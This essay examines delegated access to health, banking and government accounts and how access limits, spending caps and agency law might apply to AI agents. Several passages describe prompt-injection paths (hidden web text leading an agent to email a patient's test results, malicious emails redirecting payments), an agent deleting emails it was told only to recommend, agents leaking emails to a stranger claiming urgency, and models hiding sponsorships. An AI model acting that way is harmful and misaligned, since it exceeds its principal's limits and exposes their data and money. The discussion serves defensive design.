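Patients in the study generally said they would be uncomfortable if a caregiver learned of a stigmatised condition, or if anyone but a spouse saw their bills. Sharing their password gave caregivers access to both, and the patients did not realise how much caregivers could see. A menu of access levels at least makes the patient think about what to share. The study is too small to show how common these problems are, but it gives reason to doubt that sharing a password is informed consent to share everything in the account.

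### Helpers with bank accounts

Banking studies find similar behaviour. Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022), in *Unofficial Proxies*, surveyed 42 people in Canada who helped older adults with banking. Many helped through online banking, especially if they were older adults themselves, and they often knew the other person's login details. *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States* (Foong, Zakaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28% in that survey had formal access and 59% knew the login details. Some helpers may have had both, like L, who had registered her power of attorney with Lloyds but used Mrs G's app.

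In a 2024 paper, Havens and Latulipe looked at proxy accounts for older adults and the people who help them with money. Foong and colleagues cite the paper for its warning that even well-meaning helpers may overstep, and as a recent call for formal access tools.

Foong and colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 657 US adults aged 21 or over, between December 2022 and February 2023. They defined a "digital proxy" as anyone who had ever helped another adult with an online financial, legal or medical account. Of the respondents, 320 (49%) had been proxies. 261 had helped with finances and 248 with medical matters, including 189 who had helped with both.

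The survey classed proxies as formal if they had a joint account, a caregiver account or their own separate login, and as informal otherwise. About a third of the proxies for finances were informal, as were about a third of those for medical matters, with 89 informal proxies in each area. The two groups only partly overlapped, so 146 of the 320 proxies (46%) had been informal in at least one area.

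"Informal" is broad enough to include someone who sits beside their father while he types his own password, which is hardly credential sharing. Only about half of the informal proxies, or roughly 10% of the whole sample, knew the other person's username and password. At least 34 people had used the account when its owner wasn't there.

The definition can also hide password sharing. People reported every kind of access they had ever used, and any formal access put them in the formal group for that area. A man who once had a joint account with his father and now uses his mother's banking password would count as a formal proxy. The survey also relied on self-reports, and some people may not have wanted to admit using someone else's password.

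Foong and colleagues estimate that informal access involves about 18 million US adults, but this is inconsistent with their finding that 22% of a nationally representative sample were informal proxies, which would be more than 50 million adults. The percentages are safer to use than the national total.

In the survey, account owners most often needed help because they were unfamiliar with the technology, saw the app as a difficult task to avoid, or found it hard to use. Physical and cognitive limitations were less common reasons. Many of these owners could presumably have made their own decisions and granted formal access if doing so had been easier than using the account itself, but someone who finds a banking app too hard would probably struggle with its permissions menu too.

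### Would people treat AI agents the same way?

None of these studies involved AI agents, but the effect of convenience probably carries over. Advice to share passwords was most common at hospitals that offered no proxy accounts, and users of AI agents usually have no proxy option either, because proxy accounts are designed for people. Cleveland Clinic, for example, describes a proxy as a person the patient chooses, and someone creating a MyChart account has to identify themselves. Giving an AI agent the patient's login is also quicker than setting up a proxy account, which may take days and a trip to the hospital. ChatGPT's cloud browser prompts the user for the password in the middle of a task, when they most want to continue.

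The percentages are a poor guide to AI agent use, however. Most of Foong and colleagues' informal proxies gave some help while sitting beside the account's owner, who could see what they were doing. An AI agent often works alone, so it is more like the much smaller group who used an account in its owner's absence. The people being helped may also differ. In the surveys they often struggled with technology, while many early users of AI agents are probably comfortable with it and want to save time. Such users might manage permissions more carefully or be quicker to skip them.

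Patients could be more or less willing to share a password with an AI agent than with a relative. A father may share his password with his daughter because he has known her for forty years, and he has no such history with an AI company. But he may also be hiding a diagnosis from her that he wouldn't mind software reading. The patients in the 2018 interviews worried about what relatives would learn, and using an AI agent instead avoids that embarrassment. There is still a privacy risk, because the company that runs the agent may hold the information, and HIPAA generally doesn't bind a company just because a patient chose to use its product.

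A caregiver who misuses a parent's account risks a family rift and perhaps prosecution. These risks don't deter an AI agent, although the company behind it could be sued or lose customers. Patients who count on those deterrents have less protection with an agent, but they may not be more cautious. The patients in the 2018 interviews mostly thought their medical information was of little interest to anyone and were not very worried about its security.

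AI agents could avoid some of the harms of human password sharing. People often reuse passwords, so a caregiver who learns a patient's portal password may also be able to open the patient's bank account. Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser are designed to hide the password from the model, which reduces this risk. A company could also program its agent to identify itself in every message to a clinician, whereas human caregivers did so about half the time. If the company chose not to, clinicians would have to guess who wrote the messages from any of its users' accounts.

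The failed awareness campaign suggests that a safer way to give AI agents access will need more than publicity. It should be nearly as quick as handing over a password and appear when the user needs it. US health records already have part of such a system. Federal rules call for standard interfaces that let patients read their records through an app of their choice, and an AI agent that only had to explain a test result might be able to connect this way. But few people use the existing apps that combine records. Richwine found that 59% of people had records on more than one portal in 2024, but only 7% had used an app to combine them. Richwine could not tell whether people were unaware of these apps or did not want them.

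When a user asks about a blood test, an AI agent could offer to connect through the approved interface before asking for the portal password. The company that builds the agent would decide which option the agent offered first, much as the hospital employee on the phone did for Latulipe's callers.

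## Representatives on tax, benefit and other government accounts

A national tax agency can set one scheme for everybody, whereas each hospital decides what a proxy can see and each bank decides how far it will accommodate an attorney. About 11 million US taxpayers have authorised a tax professional to see their records or represent them, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Benefit agencies can be much stricter. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, forbids people from using another person's online account, even with permission.

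### Seeing and acting at the IRS

The IRS has separate forms for letting someone see a taxpayer's records and letting someone act for the taxpayer. Form 8821 lets a "designee" inspect and receive tax information. Form 2848, a power of attorney, lets a representative see the same information and also argue the taxpayer's case, negotiate and sign agreements.

The form also determines whom the taxpayer can name. According to the IRS, a designee can be any individual, company, partnership or other organisation. A representative must be an individual eligible to practise before the agency, such as a lawyer, a certified public accountant or an enrolled agent (a tax specialist with a federal licence). Family members, employees and other tax preparers qualify only in limited circumstances. A taxpayer could therefore use Form 8821 to let a mortgage lender check their income, but could not make the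 lender their representative.

The IRS (2026) also describes two lighter permissions that need neither form:

| Permission | Who can hold it | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney (Form 2848) | An eligible individual | Seeing records and acting for the taxpayer | When the taxpayer revokes it or the representative withdraws |
| Tax information authorization (Form 8821) | Any person or organisation | Seeing records | When the taxpayer revokes it or the designee withdraws |
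| Third-party designee (named on the tax return) | Any person | Discussing that return and answering certain notices about it | One year after the return's due date |
| Oral disclosure | Anyone the taxpayer brings into a call or meeting | Hearing the taxpayer's information on the issue under discussion | Normally when the conversation ends |

Oral disclosure is a very narrow permission. The IRS employee confirms who the taxpayer and helper are and what they want to discuss, and records the permission on the taxpayer's account. If the helper calls again the next day, the taxpayer has to give permission again.

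On Form 2848, the taxpayer must specify the matters it covers by listing the kind of tax, the form number and the years, such as income tax, Form 1040, 2024. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021) say the agency will return any form that lists "All years" or "All taxes". In one of their examples, Diana authorises John to represent her on her 2019 income tax. John cannot represent her when the IRS proposes a penalty over employment taxes that her company owes, because she did not list that matter.

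The IRS also withholds some powers. A representative may not cash a taxpayer's refund cheque or direct the money into an account belonging to the representative or their firm. Other powers require the taxpayer to tick an extra box:

- Re-delegation, by adding another representative or appointing a substitute.
- Agreeing to let the IRS disclose the taxpayer's return to someone else.
- Signing the tax return, which the IRS allows only if the taxpayer is ill or injured, is abroad for at least 60 days before the deadline, or has the agency's permission for another good reason.

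Naming a representative does not relieve the taxpayer of any tax obligation. If an accountant forgets to send a payment, the taxpayer still owes it.

### Approval by both sides

A taxpayer can still send either form by post or fax with a handwritten signature, but Tax Pro Account, an IRS website for representatives and designees, is faster. According to the IRS's *Manage authorizations in real-time with Tax Pro Account* (2026), the representative enters both people's details, selects the tax matters and periods, and signs. The taxpayer then has 120 days to log in to their own IRS account and approve the request. The IRS's *Request a power of attorney (POA) or tax information authorization (TIA)* explains that these requests can generally cover the last 20 years and the next three.

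Once the taxpayer approves, the permission appears immediately in the Centralized Authorization File (CAF), the IRS's register of representatives and designees. Each representative or designee has a nine-digit CAF number, and IRS staff check the register before discussing a taxpayer's affairs with them. The number identifies a representative but does not show that they are qualified. To see all their active authorisations online, representatives must first link their CAF number to their online account, using a PIN that the IRS posts to the address it has on file.

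The Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) wanted the IRS to offer online authorisation to taxpayers who don't have an online account, but the IRS refused. In TAS's *MSP #7*, the IRS argues that requiring the taxpayer and the representative to log in and sign separately is a key protection against fraud. TAS agrees that the taxpayer must consent, but suggests they could prove consent in other ways, such as with a temporary approval code or a video identity check.

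The IRS's safeguard assumes that different people control the two accounts. If a taxpayer has left an AI agent logged in to their IRS account, the agent might be able to approve a request itself, perhaps after reading instructions in a malicious email. A video check would be more likely to involve the taxpayer. The IRS already requires a similar check when a representative uploads a form that the taxpayer signed electronically and remotely. The representative must compare the taxpayer's photo ID with a selfie or the taxpayer's face on a video call, and attest that they have verified the taxpayer's identity.

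### Ending access at the IRS

A taxpayer can end a power of attorney by appointing a new representative for the same matters and years, which normally revokes the old authorisation. To end it without naming a replacement, they can write "REVOKE" across the top of the old form, sign and date it, and post or fax it to the IRS. Representatives can withdraw more easily through Tax Pro Account, which updates the register at once.

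In the 2025 fiscal year, people created more than 170,000 authorisations through Tax Pro Account and withdrew over 600,000, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #5*. Many representatives were probably clearing out old paper authorisations, which the account also displays and which would otherwise have stayed in force.

The automatic revocation triggered by a new Form 2848 does not extend to an existing Form 8821, so a taxpayer who changes accountants may unknowingly leave the old one able to read their records.

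The register also lets the IRS suspend a CAF number it suspects has been compromised, which stops the representative from acting for any client while the agency investigates. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants faster reviews and clearer notices, because suspensions harm clients who have done nothing wrong. The IRS says there are fairly few such cases and that it can't reveal much during an investigation, but it has agreed to look for improvements.

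### Canada's Represent a Client

Canada lets a wider range of people act for a taxpayer. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA account help* describes Represent a Client, an online portal for representatives, who can be anyone, including a friend, relative, bookkeeper or lawyer. Each representative signs in through their own account and receives a RepID, an identifier that the taxpayer can use to authorise them.

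According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Authorize a representative*, level 1 access to a personal account lets a representative see information, and level 2 also lets them make certain changes. Businesses can also grant level 3, which lets the representative authorise others, including at level 3. If a business owner gives a finance director level 3, the director could add representatives the owner has never met.

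A taxpayer can add a representative from their own account. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Brochure* explains that the taxpayer chooses the level of access, decides whether to allow it online or only offline, and can set an expiry date. Someone whose sister is helping with one year's return could set her access to expire in June, so they don't have to remember to remove her.

The representative can also make the request. The Canada Revenue Agency cancels it unless the taxpayer confirms it within 10 business days, according to the agency's *Confirm my representative's authorization request*. A taxpayer can also authorise the representative by signing a certification page and giving the representative details from an assessment notice at least six months old (the agency's statement of a person's tax). This is a weaker check, since a relative might find the notice and forge the signature. The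 agency says it may still contact the taxpayer to verify the request.

The taxpayer can also authorise a firm, which then decides which employees get access. A colleague can then cover when an accountant goes on holiday, but as with Gmail's groups, the account holder no longer chooses the individuals.

Canadian taxpayers can see new requests from representatives in their account and ask for an email when one arrives. The Canada Revenue Agency's guide to confirming representatives does not describe a log of what a representative later views or changes. Cleveland Clinic's patients, by contrast, can see who has opened their health record and when. A taxpayer who suspects that a representative has looked through old returns may have to ask the agency.

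### Checking a power of attorney by code in the UK

In England and Wales, an online service lets an organisation check a lasting power of attorney without seeing the paper document. The attorney or account holder signs in and creates an access code for the organisation. According to the government page *View a lasting power of attorney*, the code has 13 characters and begins with V. A bank employee, for example, enters the code and the account holder's surname, checks that the right person and type of power appear, and gives the bank's name.

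The bank then sees a summary of the power, including whether it is still valid and any instructions the account holder wrote into it. The service records the bank's name and the date, so the account holder and the other attorneys can see who has checked the document. A code lasts 30 days, according to a Ministry of Justice answer published by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business.

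Attorneys can create a code only for lasting powers of attorney registered in England and Wales since the start of 2016. Attorneys with an older document, and anyone acting under an enduring power of attorney, must show the registered paper document or a certified copy, according to *Using the donor's LPA access codes and View an LPA*.

An organisation can also have good reasons to refuse a request when the code works:

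- The account holder's instructions may forbid what the attorney wants to do, as *Using the View an LPA service* warns.
- The account holder may still be able to decide for themselves. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Use a lasting power of attorney your questions answered* (2020) says that attorneys must normally wait until the account holder cannot make the decision even with support. A power over property and money can apply earlier if the account holder chose that.
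- The person presenting the code may not be the attorney. Anyone who has the code and knows the surname could enter them, so the organisation needs to check the person's identity separately.

The service also can't give an attorney a login if the bank hasn't built one. A code might have saved L some paperwork at Lloyds, but it would not have given her access to the app.

The service's narrow scope would be useful for an AI agent, because an attorney could create a code and ask the agent to send it to the water company without sharing their login to the government service. If the agent leaked the code, anyone who obtained it could read a summary of the power of attorney for up to 30 days but could not change it. The water company would still have to decide whether to discuss the account with an AI agent.

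### Social Security's ban on shared logins

The US Social Security Administration lets people manage their benefits through an online account called my Social Security. The agency's *Create an Account* tells users that nobody else can create or use the account for them, "even with your written or verbal permission". It warns that anyone who signs in as another person misrepresents their identity to the government and could face criminal or civil penalties. Married couples get no exception, and the agency's *Account FAQs & Help* tells them not to share even an email address.

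A person can still appoint a representative in writing to deal with the agency, but that does not entitle the representative to use the person's online account. A man who finds the website confusing therefore has no approved way to let his daughter use it for him, although she could sit beside him while he uses it.

The agency has a separate scheme for people who cannot manage their benefits. It appoints a "representative payee", a person or organisation that receives the money and must spend or save it for the beneficiary. The Treasury does not recognise a power of attorney for handling federal benefit payments, so a daughter with full authority over her mother's bank accounts must still apply to become her payee.

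The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025) describes how the Social Security Administration chooses a payee to manage someone's benefits. The agency first decides whether the beneficiary needs one. It presumes that adults can manage their own benefits unless a court has found otherwise or there is evidence, such as a doctor's statement, that they can't. It then verifies the identity of the person applying to be payee, asks about serious criminal convictions, checks whether it has removed them before for misusing funds, and interviews them face to face where feasible. An adult can name up to three preferred payees in advance, but the agency makes the final choice. In fiscal year 2024, about 5.7 million payees managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people, just over half of them children.

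The payee must meet the beneficiary's current needs first and save what is left. Under the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Representative Payees*, a payee may not keep the benefits in their own bank account, and the account they use must make clear that the money belongs to the beneficiary. Payees must keep records of what they spend and save, and provide them if the agency asks. Many must also file an annual report. A payee who misuses the money must repay it, and a court can impose a fine or prison sentence.

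Spouses are exempt from the annual report, as are parents who live with the child or disabled adult they care for. These exemptions probably cover a large share of payees, since relatives serve over 85% of beneficiaries who have payees. Exempt payees still have to keep records, but nobody might check those records unless something goes wrong.

According to the Social Security Administration's *FAQs for Payee Accounting*, an individual payee files reports online by signing in to their own my Social Security account, which lists the people they serve. An organisation cannot have an account, so each employee who files reports needs their own. The agency can therefore give someone their own login for handling matters involving another person's benefits. It could presumably offer something similar to the daughter of a capable adult, perhaps starting with permission to view payments.

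### What governments add to delegation

Some private services offer parts of this. Gmail gives delegates their own logins, and many patient portals have named levels of access. Such services rarely combine these features with a register of representatives and a legal duty to account for what the representative does.

A register saves representatives from having to explain the same authority repeatedly, as some attorneys had to at British banks. An IRS employee can look up a representative in the CAF and see which matters and years the representative can discuss. The benefit depends on entering authorisations quickly, though, and tax professionals have told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that the IRS's manual processing is still slow and prone to errors.

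A legal duty to report makes the records more useful. Someone holding power of attorney under the American model law normally produces records only on request, while Social Security sends many payees an annual form without waiting for a complaint. A dishonest payee could lie on the form, but investigators could then compare the false statement with bank records.

### Whether an AI agent could register

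These schemes apply to people and organisations, and the agencies' main instructions do not cover AI agents. The IRS's May 2026 steps for Tax Pro Account do not mention them, nor do its August 2026 advice on third-party authorisations and the Social Security Administration's page on who may use an account. For now, users have to work out how the existing wording applies to agents.

Only individuals can be representatives under Form 2848, so neither an AI agent nor the company that runs it qualifies. An agent also has no licence to practise before the IRS and cannot sign the declaration that every representative must make.

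Form 8821 is more promising because a taxpayer could name the AI company as their designee, which would let the company see the tax records covered by the form. An agent with access to those records could explain why a refund was smaller than last year's without having the taxpayer's password, but it could not argue with the IRS about it. The company would still need an approved way to pass the records to its software. The IRS lets tax businesses add authorised users to their Tax Pro Account, but does not say whether software can be one.

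A licensed accountant could use an AI agent while remaining the named representative. Form 2848 already has a box that the client must tick before a representative can get their IRS records through an intermediate service provider, a private company that sells subscriptions to software for retrieving, storing and displaying tax records. A similar box for AI agents would tell the client that software will read their records, and the accountant would still be responsible for anything sent to the IRS. Adding the box would be a modest change, and probably a better first step than trying to license the software.

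Canada's rules might let an AI company do more. A firm can register with Represent a Client, and a taxpayer can give it level 2 access, which lets it make certain changes. But the portal gives access to the firm's employees, so the company would probably have to put a person in charge of the login. If that employee approved thousands of changes a day without reading them, their name in the register would be little evidence of human review, and the agency would need to ask what they had checked.

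The Social Security Administration's ban is harder to interpret. The agency bans other users so that it can be sure who is signed in, and an AI agent working unattended makes that less certain. A user could still argue that an AI agent is a tool, like a browser, and that "anyone else" refers to people. The Social Security Administration's *Terms of Service* also state that the agency may monitor use and block anyone it suspects of misuse. Until the agency says that AI agents are allowed, it would be unwise to let one use the account.

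An AI agent could help a payee more safely without signing in to the account. It could sort receipts and bank statements and draft the annual report, which the payee would check and submit under their own login. An AI company is unlikely to become a payee itself. Organisations can serve as payees, but only certain non-profit groups and government agencies can charge a fee. The benefits agency also wants payees to judge what a vulnerable person needs, so a payee has to notice when the person's winter coat has worn out as well as pay the rent.

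If a tax agency registered AI companies, it would have to decide what each registration number covered. With one number per company, a suspension over a fault that affected a few taxpayers could cut off a million of them the day before the filing deadline. The agency could instead give each AI agent, or at least each version of the software, its own number and suspend only the faulty one.

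## Which limits on delegates would work for AI agents

Google doesn't let a Gmail delegate change the account holder's password. If a parent and child agree on a monthly limit for a Chase card, however, nothing stops the child from going over it, so the parent has to trust the child. Whether the service enforces a limit matters more with an AI agent, because most of the reasons for trusting a person to keep a limit don't apply to software.

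### How an AI agent differs from a human delegate

An AI agent works much faster than a person, and many copies of it can run at once. A human assistant who misreads an instruction might send three wrong emails before anyone notices, whereas an agent could send three thousand. Rules for human delegates rarely limit the number of actions, because a person can do only a limited number in a working day.

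An AI agent is also open to prompt injection. Con artists fool people too, but someone who has just had one odd request tends to be wary of the next. Surapani and colleagues point out that filtering suspicious text, or marking it as untrusted, only lowers the odds that an agent obeys it, and that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 2% chance of working and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred would work is about 87%. Once an attempt works, the harm depends on what the agent has permission to do at that moment. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe AI agents that disclosed 124 emails after someone other than their owner presented a request as urgent. The emails contained Social Security numbers, bank accounts and medical records.

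A human delegate who breaks a limit can lose a job, a friendship or a lawsuit. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom at stake, as Cheong and colleagues note, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that penalties target disloyalty, which is often how human delegates do harm, whereas AI agents often do harm through incompetence. Giving software its own money to lose might make matters worse. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program that cared about its own resources would have the same conflicts of interest that the law tries to control in people.

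### Actions withheld from every delegate

Gmail does not let delegates change the account's password. This limit would work unchanged for an AI agent with its own login, because Google's servers would refuse the request regardless of what the agent had read or how often it asked. The limit fails if the agent works in the account holder's session. Many sites require the old password to set a new one, but this is little protection if the agent can use a password manager.

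The list of withheld actions should probably be longer for an AI agent than for a person. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a February 2026 incident in which an AI security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails anyway. She had relied on the agent to follow that limit, whereas a mail server that let the agent label messages for deletion but not delete them would have prevented the deletions.

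*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a more general control that limits how many irreversible actions an agent can take in a session. The software around the agent keeps the count, and the agent cannot raise the limit.

### View-only access

Suppose a woman gives her AI agent view-only access to her father's health record so it can remind her of his appointments. She also lets it send email from her own account. While looking up where to park at the clinic, the agent opens a web page with hidden text saying that visitors must confirm by emailing the patient's latest test results to an address. The agent reads the results and sends them.

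The hospital's limit held because nothing in the record changed, and the mail provider saw an ordinary message from a customer entitled to send it, but a stranger now has the father's diagnosis. Surapani and colleagues use a similar sequence, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, to show why checking each action separately is not enough. The agent could also leak the diagnosis without email, by putting it in the address of a web page that the attacker controls.

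View-only access therefore needs a further limit on where the data can go. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) stresses that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. The hospital relies on the daughter, as a human proxy, to understand this. It cannot enforce this rule on her AI agent because it does not control her mailbox.

The company that runs the agent is better placed, if everything the agent reads and sends passes through the company's software. It could label the test results as private and block any message that contained them, unless the daughter had approved the recipient. Zhou and Zhang call this approach information-flow control and note that it depends on accurate labels. Summaries are difficult to label because if the agent writes "his kidneys are getting worse", the label has to follow the meaning as well as the copied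 words. Giving the record to an agent that can't send anything, and the mailbox to a different agent, would be cruder but probably more reliable.

Even without an attacker, the father's record goes to the company whose servers run the model. Zhou and Zhang treat this transfer as a separate step that needs its own permission.

### Lists of permitted matters

A list of permitted matters, like the taxes and years on IRS Form 2848, would work well for AI agents if the service checked each request against it. If the list covered only 2024, the IRS's computers could refuse an agent's request for 2019, even if hidden text had tricked the agent into making it.

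Lists are harder to enforce when they name a purpose. A human assistant understands "anything to do with my trip to Lisbon", but a mail server can't reliably identify which messages relate to the trip. Surapani and colleagues found the same gap in the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to businesses. These controls can specify which functions an agent may use, but not which task justifies using them.

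In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it more practical to restrict what an agent can reach than to list everything it may do, because agents come up with actions nobody listed. For the trip, the account holder could move the relevant messages into one Outlook folder and give the agent access only to that folder.

The list of what an AI agent can access should also be shorter than a human delegate's. An accountant with permission to see ten years of tax returns will probably open only the two or three that matter. An AI agent may read all ten, and anything it has read could leak.

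### Spending caps

A spending cap would work for AI agents if the card issuer checks it against the final amount. A limit on each purchase, like Apple's, is weak protection by itself. The cap should apply to total spending over a set period, and it works better with a limit on the number of payments and a list of permitted payees.

Caps at different companies do not combine into one. An account holder who lets an agent spend up to $100 at each of four shops has allowed it to spend $400, and no shop can see what the agent spent at the other three. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in this field. For money, a simple remedy is to put every purchase on one card so that the issuer sees them all. It is harder to cap the total number of emails an agent sends from accounts at several providers.

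Riedl and Desai see credit limits as some protection, because a purchase above the limit would fail. But a credit limit reflects what the bank will lend, not what the account holder wanted to spend, so an $8,000 limit does little to protect someone who asked an agent for $30 of groceries.

### Joint approval

Two attorneys who must act together protect the account holder because each can spot the other's mistake or dishonesty. Two AI agents built on the same model would be a poor substitute, since the same hidden text could mislead both. The second approver for an AI agent should be a person, who should receive the request by a route the agent cannot use, such as a prompt on their phone. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, sends every request for review to the human and does not let an agent approve requests from another agent working under it.

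Joint approval can work for an AI agent, but only for a small share of its actions, mainly because an agent makes so many requests. Two sisters who share a power of attorney might sign four payments a month, while an agent could ask for forty approvals a day. The account holder would soon give them by reflex, as Meta's executives feared with Muse. Surapani and colleagues recommend saving approval for decisions that matter and showing the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced it. A prompt reading "Pay $180 to this account; the account number came from an email received today" would give someone a fair chance of catching a fraud.

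### Bans on re-delegation

Agency law, which governs acting on behalf of others, generally forbids a delegate to appoint another delegate. Kolt sets out two exceptions, one for when the delegate reasonably believes that the account holder consents and one for emergencies that require action when the account holder cannot be reached. The emergency exception would be dangerous to extend to AI agents, because those described by Cheong and colleagues readily gave away emails when a stranger claimed urgency.

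A service can only partly enforce a ban on delegates passing on their access. It can stop an AI agent from adding another delegate to the account, but it cannot monitor what the agent does outside the service. If the agent splits a job among several helper agents that all use its credential, the service will register a single delegate.

A complete ban may be unnecessary if no helper can ever do more than the agent that created it. In *Bounded Agents*, the surrounding software sets each helper's scope to the overlap between two things, what its parent may do and what the helper's own role requires:

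helper's scope = parent's scope ∩ scope of the helper's role

For example, if an agent that may read and label mail creates a helper whose role is to read and send, the helper can only read.

Spending limits need an extra rule, because giving three helpers a $100 cap each would let them spend $300 in total. *AESP* reserves each helper's limit from the parent's remaining budget. If the parent has $100 and two helpers are given $40 each, $20 is left, so the system rejects a request for a third helper with a $40 limit. The protocol also limits the length of the chain of agents and requires the account holder to sign for each new helper. Signing for two or three helpers would be reasonable, but the account holder would find it tedious if an agent created dozens.

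### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, divide delegation into six types that software can check. They had AI agents in mind, but the human arrangements fit too:

| Type | What the delegate gets | Human case |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the account holder can do | L using Mrs G's Lloyds app |
| Scoped | Some of the account holder's actions or records | Billing-only access at MyMichigan |
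| Conditional | Authority while a condition holds | A third-party mandate, which lapses if the account holder loses mental capacity |
| Temporal | Authority for a set time | A third-party designee named on a US tax return |
| Depth-bounded | Authority that can pass on a fixed number of times | A Capital One account manager, who can add authorized users but not another account manager |
| Group | Authority that needs several people's approval | Two attorneys who must act together |

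Ibrahim and Li write the depth limit as *K*. An ordinary authorized user has *K* = 0 and cannot pass on the right to spend, while an account manager has *K* = 1. Canada's level 3 access for businesses has no such limit, because each holder can grant level 3 to someone else.

The types can be combined. The IRS's permission to sign a return is both scoped and conditional, since it covers one act and applies only in certain circumstances. Sharing a password is much closer to full delegation than a general power of attorney, which is scoped under the American model law because it leaves out the power to make gifts or re-delegate unless the document grants it.

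In Ibrahim and Li's system, an AI agent can open a file only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to, and an unbroken chain of delegation connects it to a person who may open the file. If someone delegates to an agent for an hour, the agent loses access when the hour ends or when its session leaves that part of the organisation. The system checks both conditions at every request, whereas an OAuth token's contents stay fixed once a service has issued it.

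In the classification, Ibrahim and Li leave each field to decide what counts as a narrower scope, which can be awkward. At MyMichigan, one access level lets a proxy view the record and another covers only appointments and messages. Neither includes the other, so a proxy with one could not pass on the other as a narrower scope.

### What agency law adds

Access controls determine what an AI agent can do. Agency law also covers how a delegate should act within those limits. A delegate's actual authority includes implied authority, as in the card rules, and it can extend further than the account holder expects. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add prices to the overnight document example. They think an assistant who chose a $150 courier over $100 and $75 services would probably be within their authority, because the job was urgent and the employer named no price.

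The law also requires delegates to follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority (obedience), work as competently as similar delegates normally do (care), and put the account holder's interests first (loyalty). Riedl and Desai's earlier paper shows why loyalty matters even when every access control works. In its example, a user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and chooses the $450 seller because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is under the cap and the item is right, but a human delegate who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

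Desai and Riedl use agency law to identify harms, then look for engineering that prevents them. Because the threat of a lawsuit does not deter an AI agent, they would limit it through APIs, which accept only certain requests, instead of punishing it. They would also train models to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they act for, in addition to the usual aims of being helpful, honest and harmless.

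Kolt doubts that the law's ordinary methods will be enough. Monitoring an agent that works at superhuman speed and scale is expensive, and people struggle to supervise a system built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they might fail in the same ways. Monitoring also identifies problems without preventing them.

Desai and Riedl reply that software can monitor a delegate better than one person can watch another. They have a good case when a rule is exact, because a computer can check every payment against a cap, however fast the payments come, and block any that exceed it. Their case is weaker for questions of judgement, such as whether an agent chose the best insurance policy. It also depends on the agent going through an API or some other checkpoint, which many websites still don't provide.

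Another problem, described by Lee (2025) in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, is that the companies that develop AI agents have a persistent and largely hidden influence over agents that supposedly act for their users. Lee calls these companies "shadow principals", because a principal in agency law is the person for whom a delegate acts. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the same term to platforms and advertisers as well.

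Training a model to be loyal to its user will not help much if the company that trains it profits from disloyalty. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The models also concealed the sponsorship, and promoted payday loans when given hidden instructions to do so.

Lee wants to adapt agency law to these companies rather than abandon it. One option is to treat the company as the user's legal delegate and the AI agent as the company's subagent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, rejects this because a subagent must be personally liable and must put the user ahead of the company that appointed it, and an AI agent meets neither condition. According to the submission, the only plausible arrangement is for the company to be the delegate and to be fully responsible for whatever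 its AI agent does, though companies often use their terms of service to limit what users can recover.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want a statute to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, because they doubt that courts would create one from existing law. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, avoid steering users against their interests, and use users' data only for the task unless they consent to more. Some high-stakes actions would also need the user's consent. This seems better than looking for loyalty in the software, because a company can pay damages. Breaches would still be hard to detect. The user in Riedl and Desai's example lost $25 and probably never saw the $425 offer. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough and also want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission.

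### An example: two bills and a monthly cap

Suppose Ruth wants an AI agent to pay her electricity and water bills, up to $250 a month in total. Her instruction fits in one sentence, but it takes several rules to carry out, and they belong in different places:

| Rule | Who applies it | How |
|---|---|---|
| See and pay Ruth's bills, but change nothing else | Each utility company | It gives the agent a separate login, tied to Ruth's customer number |
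| Pay only these two companies | Card issuer | It gives the agent a card token that works nowhere else |
| Spend at most $250 a month | Card issuer | It adds up all payments, including pending ones |
| Go over $250 only if Ruth agrees | Card issuer | It sends a request to Ruth's phone |
| Create no helper agents | The agent's provider | Its software blocks them |
| Send billing details nowhere else | The agent's provider | Its software checks outgoing messages |
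| Question a bill that looks wrong | The AI agent | It compares the bill with earlier ones and asks Ruth |

In Ibrahim and Li's terms, this is scoped and conditional delegation with *K* = 0, and payments above the cap need group approval.

In a normal month, electricity costs $130 and water $70, so both payments go through. In January the electricity bill rises to $195. If the agent pays it first, only $55 remains for a $70 water bill, and the issuer asks Ruth to approve the extra $15.

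If a fraudulent email tells the agent that the water company collects its payments through another firm, the issuer declines the payment because that firm is not on the list. A different email might name the real water company but give a stranger's customer number, so that Ruth's money pays the stranger's bill. The issuer would approve this payment, because the payee is permitted and the amount is under the cap. Only the water company could stop it, by refusing to let the agent's login pay any account but Ruth's.

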